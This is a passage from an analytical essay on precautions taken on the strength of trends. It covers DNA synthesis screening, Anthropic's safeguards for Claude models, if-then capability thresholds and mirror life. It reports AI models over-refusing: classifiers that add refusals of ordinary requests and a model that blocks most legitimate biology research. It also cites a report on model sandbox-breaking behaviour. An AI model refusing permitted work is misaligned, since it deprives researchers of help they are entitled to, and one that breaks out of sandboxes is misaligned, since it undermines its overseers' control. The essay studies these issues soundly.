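Trends weaken one side of the dilemma, the difficulty of prediction, because AI scores can show roughly when an ability might arrive, before anyone has used it. Scores are much less help in predicting what people or AI agents will do with the ability, which is the kind of consequence Collingridge (1980) thought nobody could predict early on. In *The social control of technology*, he therefore favoured choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake, rather than relying on better forecasts.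 That advice is sound where correction is possible, but nobody can undo an open-weight release or a pandemic.

### When nobody can defend a probability

All of these calculations need a probability, even if only to compare with the break-even figure. Sunstein (2014) describes regulations whose costs and benefits both span a wide range, with no way to say how likely each point is. Economists since Frank Knight have called this uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities can be measured.

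One response is to compare the range of credible probabilities with the break-even probability. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, says break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. The precaution is worth taking if even the lowest credible probability is above break-even, and not worth taking if even the highest is below it. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts runs from 0.005% to 1%, which includes the break-even probability of 0.05%, so the range doesn't settle whether this precaution is worth taking.

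Farber objects that an agency too uncertain to give a single estimate may be no better at giving bounds. Its staff may have approved similar projects for years without an accident and come to treat a small risk as none. Farber also warns against asking only whether the probability is more likely than not to exceed break-even, because a small chance that the probability is very high can outweigh the rest. With equal weights, for example, 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% average 0.44%. That is nearly nine times the break-even figure and comes mostly from the 1%, although nobody can defend the equal weights either.

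Another response is to compare worst cases and ignore probabilities, as the maximin rule does. Mueller and Stewart quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that this treats the worst imaginable outcome as certain. They also describe how the US Department of Homeland Security gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target with 75 points for vulnerability and consequences and no chance of attack would outrank one with 50 points and the maximum likelihood.

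A more promising approach is to look for steps that do reasonably well in many possible futures. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars.

| | Harm never feasible | Feasible late | Feasible soon | Feasible soon and 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Staged safeguards | 1 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Prohibition | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first three futures, staged safeguards cost at most $1 billion more than the best choice, while each of the other courses is $6 billion worse than the best in at least one future. Adding the last column reverses the ranking, because staged safeguards cost $50 billion more than prohibition in that future. Choosing which futures to include in the table therefore amounts to judging which are likely enough to count. The method is still useful because critics can see that judgment and dispute it.

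In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a cap on how much a technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, however the company learns about the dangers and however far it discounts harm to others. But their regulator starts with a definite probability that the technology is dangerous, so the result doesn't help a regulator who has no idea what probability to start from.

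### Ranking precautions

Precautions differ greatly in how strong a trend must be to justify them. The table ranks six kinds of precaution, with invented figures for the yearly cost of each and the share of a $1 trillion loss it would prevent.

| Precaution | Cost | Share prevented | Break-even probability per year | What the trend evidence has to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports | $5 million | 0.02 | 1 in 4,000 | The measure may keep rising |
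| Preparing a safeguard without using it | $20 million | 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 | The threshold could arrive within the lead time |
| Checks on orders and customers | $100 million | 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 | An obstacle on a known route to harm is weakening |
| Supervised tests before release | $1 billion | 0.3 | 1 in 300 | The next products may be near the threshold |
| A limit on the speed of scaling up | $10 billion | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | The threshold is near, and delay would bring evidence or defences |
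| Prohibition | $100 billion | 0.8 | 1 in 8 | All five steps of the argument very probably hold |

If the forecast is badly wrong and the trend stops next year, the first two precautions will have wasted a few million dollars, and the remaining spending can be cancelled. They are also worth more than the table suggests, because the break-even figure leaves out the evidence they produce or the lead time they save. The case for checks on orders depends little on the AI trend in particular, since it is older than that trend.

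Mistakes do more harm with the precautions further down the table. A limit on scaling up needs a threshold for how fast is too fast, so it depends on measurements of capability level that two competent testers may not agree on. Prohibition is the hardest precaution to justify from a trend, and the hardest to undo if the trend proves misleading.

The order of the table isn't fixed. Banning a single experiment that offers little benefit might have almost no downside, and the ban would then belong near the top. Monitoring would belong lower down if it required companies to hand over secrets that a thief could use.

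## Learning from precautions that were based on trends

Governments, AI companies and scientists have already had to make such choices with money at stake and incomplete evidence. Between 2024 and 2026, the US government tightened the screening of synthetic DNA, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on an AI model without proof that the model needed them, AI companies tied future safeguards to measured thresholds, and a group of biologists warned against creating "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody could yet make. For each case, the useful questions are which trend people cited, how sound it was, what remained speculative, what burdens the precaution imposed, and what would justify loosening or tightening it.

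### DNA screening in the United States

Screening stayed voluntary for years after synthesis companies formed their consortium in 2009. The US government issued guidance in 2010, but companies were free to ignore it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, by 2017 the consortium estimated that its members had 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes, which left a fifth outside the scheme.

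In April 2024, the US government first made research funding conditional on where researchers bought synthetic DNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, explains that from 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-sciences funding were to buy it only from suppliers that followed the framework. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The National Institutes of Health kept to the 2024 version, while other organisations stopped implementing it.

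The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. It requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check every order of 50 bases or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The government is phasing the rules in over 340 days, so they will take full effect about two and a half years after the 2024 requirement was due to start.

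王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, connects the policy with growing concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. AI models have become better at answering questions about biology, but the Active Site trial found no clear gain in the laboratory. DNA prices provide even weaker support, since list prices for genes have hardly changed since 2018. Benchtop machines are a better reason for concern. The Arms Control Association reports that machines using the older chemical method made strands of about 50 bases, while newer enzymatic ones can make up to 120. These are only two data points, but they measure something the policy regulates.

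Trends may have influenced the policy less than the June open letter suggested. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the policy's political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from the industry and actual biosecurity incidents. Epstein and colleagues describe the whole history of American screening as "a progression of reactive steps".

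Three biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford said that moving from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do in little time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of its key wording vague, thought the 50-base minimum left a gap, and expected a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy has no force outside the United States and doesn't cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines.

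Esvelt's most serious objection is that the rules bind only researchers with federal funding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening would stop 60% of the dangerous orders it covers, but covers only 30% of the people who might place one. It would then stop 18% of all dangerous orders. Covering everyone would raise that to 60% and cost the suppliers that already screen little more. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone anyway, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap.

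Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would help in a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate one, so there would still be reason to fund them even if every trend in the argument turned out to be misleading. The case for screening, by contrast, depends on attackers still having to order DNA.

Monrad and colleagues, who fund work on screening DNA orders, say that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because there are new ways of assembling genomes, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They are developing better methods. Few advocates of a precaution say in advance what would make them give it up, but Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust.

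The government has to review its policy at least every four years. That is a long interval if AI is one of the reasons for the policy. METR estimated in January that the AI time horizon doubles every 131 days, and at that rate it would grow more than 2,000-fold in four years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require a review every two years, but the time horizon would still grow 48-fold in that time. A new administration could also tighten or loosen the policy at any time.

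### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called ASL-3, the third level in the company's own scheme. Anthropic's rules required this level for any model that could significantly help somebody with a basic technical background to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models.

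Anthropic had prepared because of a trend. When it released its previous leading model in February 2025, it said that its models were improving at biology and that the next one might well need ASL-3. It then tested Opus 4 by giving people up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The difference was large, but the test assessed written plans, not laboratory work.

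ASL-3 combined classifiers with more than 100 security measures meant to stop thieves from copying the model. The classifiers, which are AI systems trained to recognise forbidden content, monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of dangerous ones. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had reported that a version of the classifiers increased the computing power needed by about 24% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

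Forecasters put the yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak at well under 1%, so a year without one was overwhelmingly likely with or without the safeguards. The absence of an attack therefore can't show whether the decision was right. Evidence about what the models could do is more informative.

The Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, suggests that Opus 4 probably didn't make novices many times more successful, though it may have doubled their success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says the newer underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. Anthropic had been unable to rule out a similar ability in Opus 4, so by the company's own judgment the safeguards were at most about 15 months early. Anthropic made that judgment without a laboratory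 trial of what novices can do with the newer model.

Acting fifteen months early was better than it sounds, because waiting for proof would have worked badly. The trial's results came out in 2026, at least seven months after Opus 4's release, and were inconclusive. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have either held the model back until then or released it without the safeguards, and then faced the same decision with only slightly better evidence.

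However, the condition "we can't rule it out" is easy to meet and hard to stop meeting, because written tests are no longer reassuring once models outperform experts on them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's newer policy instead keeps ASL-3 measures across its models.

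The burden on users has also grown. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model, Opus 5. Biologists can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2, and Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor did. It still restricts biology research much more than the narrow filter of 2025 did. This may be justified for a stronger model, but the narrow filter's success is poor evidence for it because that filter burdened users much less.

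### Commitments that wait for a threshold

Anthropic's rules for Opus 4 were an example of "if-then commitments", a term Holden Karnofsky used in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, before he joined the company. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. In one of his examples, a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would have to be able to protect the model from theft and stop users from tricking it into helping.

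Nordmann complained that writers on nanotechnology started with an "if" and then wrote as though the condition had already been met. An if-then commitment keeps the condition explicit and requires someone to test whether it has been met. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can sign the same commitment. A sceptic gives up little by signing, because the safeguards are required only if the sceptic is wrong.

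Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set their own thresholds. A 2025 draft report for the state of California called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", as quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. It added that it was too early to know whether companies would be held to what they had published.

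These commitments need less forecasting than a dated plan, but they still need some. A developer tests its models only every so often, and safeguards take time to build. The warning therefore has to come at a level below the dangerous one:

warning level = dangerous level / 2^((i + l)/d)

Here i is the time between tests, l is the lead time and d is the doubling time. Suppose that a model would be dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests take place every 90 days and the safeguards take 180 days to build. The warning level is then about 15 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, 10 hours if it is 131 days and 5 hours if it is 89 days. The developer has to know roughly how fast models are improving, but it doesn't have to predict when they will reach 40 hours. This is an advantage because the slope is the most reliable part of METR's trend.

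### How thresholds fail

A threshold needs a test that can still distinguish between models when they reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly models have saturated such tests. For example, on CORE-Bench, which measures whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. A company that writes such a test into its policy may have to replace it within two years.

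When tests are no longer informative, companies rely on judgment, which is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. To assess Mythos 5.2, the company had teams work with the model for 16 hours and asked graders how long it would take to reproduce the teams' reports without it. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgment about which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but objects that Anthropic never says what number would have changed its conclusion. Without such a number, models could keep improving slightly without any being judged to have crossed the threshold.

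Companies can also change their own rules. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated theft attempts by some employees. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

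Some rule changes are improvements. Anthropic's later policy requires protection against insiders again, and there is little benefit in keeping a badly designed threshold. But Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to honour it even then. As a safeguard, companies could apply both the old and new rules to the next model and publish both results, so that outsiders could see whether the change had decided the outcome.

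### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research had its first real test in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one of two ways the company can reach it is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That seems some way off. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, with people supervising.

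The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. This threshold is much more exact than most, but people still had trouble saying whether Anthropic had reached it.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgment |
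|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | Models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock market filing | The company has met it, judging by what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

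METR calculated from the private version of the August report that the acceleration was 1.97-fold. The description "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but the difference amounts to only 11 days of ordinary progress over a year. METR later estimated the pace at Anthropic at between 1.3 and 3, so no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to KSL, METR's view is that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

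The missed or nearly missed threshold may not have mattered much for safety at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Zvi is more critical of the November system card, and argues that Anthropic couldn't be confident about Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR had reported that the company's pace had nearly doubled.

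The outside review was the most successful part of the process, because without it the public would never have seen the figure of 1.97. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have independent parties review its risk reports, but the company could still redact what METR, the reviewer, wrote.

The threshold rightly includes the words "or expect", because a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. A threshold that required observed results would be met too late. Anthropic warned investors in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

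Letting a decision rest on expectations avoids the delay, but it brings back the reliance on forecasts that if-then commitments were supposed to reduce. It also makes the decision harder to check. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it was counting on, how large a speed-up it expected, or by what date. METR also says that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

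The "then" part of the commitment was weaker than the "if" part. Anthropic's policy describes plans to record all critical AI development, to use AI to watch for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, to do ambitious security research, and to test its models more thoroughly. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Under Karnofsky's version, Anthropic would have had the safeguards ready by that day or delayed the work until they were.

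### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. Endy and Esvelt were among them, as was Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

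Chemists already make single mirror-image molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A living mirror bacterium could be dangerous for a similar reason. Immune systems rely partly on the shapes of molecules to recognise and destroy microbes, as do many of the viruses and other organisms that limit natural bacterial populations, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. The 38 scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without natural enemies.

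The harm as a whole is inferred from theory, though there is some evidence for parts of it. In an experiment in the 1990s, a mirror-image protein provoked hardly any antibodies in animals. But a mirror bacterium, unlike a single protein, would have to find enough food it could digest and grow inside a host whose chemistry didn't suit it. The scientists considered these obstacles in a technical report of about 300 pages and thought that a mirror bacterium could probably overcome them. Testing that conclusion directly would require making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists want to prevent.

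The underlying chemistry shows a trend. Researchers in China made a working mirror-image enzyme 174 amino acids long in 2016 and one about five times as long, at 883, in 2022. Extending that trend wouldn't predict when someone could make a mirror bacterium, because a bacterium needs thousands of different molecules working together. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. The scientists put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and they based that estimate on their knowledge of the missing steps rather than on a fitted curve.

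The precaution was nevertheless easy to justify. Mirror organisms come close to meeting all three of Gardiner's conditions for giving priority to avoiding the worst outcome, because nobody knows the odds, the benefits are small and the possible loss is unacceptable. Most of the useful research needs only mirror molecules, and the scientists wanted that research to continue. The precaution therefore gives up little, so the break-even probability is very low. Collingridge's dilemma is also at its mildest, since no company sells mirror organisms and no hospital depends on them.

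The response has been quick for a danger so far off. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits on the research. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy on high-risk biology, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among the prohibited work (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The policy works by refusing federal funding (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Researchers who break the rules can be ineligible for funding for up to five years. As with DNA screening, the policy does not cover private and foreign laboratories with no American funding.

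It is still unclear how early the limits should begin. Some scientists want to stop before anyone makes a mirror-image ribosome, the structure that cells use to build proteins, because making one would remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Others worry that stopping there would block valuable chemistry. An earlier limit rules out more useful research, which makes it less obvious that Gardiner's second condition still holds.

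The 38 scientists were open to changing their position if strong evidence emerged that mirror life would not be so dangerous. Studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules could supply some of that evidence safely. If somebody built a working ordinary cell from non-living parts, that would be a reason to tighten the limits, because they would have solved a large part of the problem of making a mirror cell.

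### The four cases compared

| | DNA screening policy | Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Threshold for automated AI research | Warning against mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend cited** | Better AI advice and easier DNA synthesis | Better results on biology tests | Faster improvement of AI models | Larger mirror-image molecules |
| **How sound it was** | Good for written knowledge, weak for DNA prices | Good for written plans, weak for laboratory work | Good for tasks that are easy to grade, with much of the evidence redacted | Real, but too narrow to give a date |
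| **What remained speculative** | Whether anyone would try, and whether screening would stop them | Whether Opus 4 could help a novice in practice | How much further progress would speed up, and what harm would follow | Whether a mirror bacterium could survive and spread |
| **Cost** | Work for suppliers, NIST and safety staff | More computing and some wrongly blocked requests | Monitoring and security, with no stated obligation to slow down | A small area of research given up |
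| **What would loosen it** | Attackers no longer needing to order DNA | Trials showing that novices gain little | Progress returning to its earlier pace | Evidence that immune systems can cope |
| **What would tighten it** | Large gaps found in realistic tests | Trials showing that novices gain a lot | Acceleration continuing to grow | An ordinary cell built from non-living parts |

The quality of the trend didn't predict which precaution was easiest to defend. Mirror life had the least useful trend but arguably the best case for precaution, because the limits imposed so little burden and scientists could explain the mechanism of harm in detail. Anthropic's research threshold was based on the most careful measurement, including 11 weeks of work by outsiders, but led to the least definite action.

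The precautions also differed in how early they came. Scientists warned about mirror life at least ten years before anyone will be able to create it, if their estimate is right. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 were perhaps a year early, but it announced that it had met its research threshold while it was still working out how to respond. The American screening rules will take full effect 25 years after scientists first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Anyone who read about that experiment could have seen the reason for the rules long before AI could explain the procedure.
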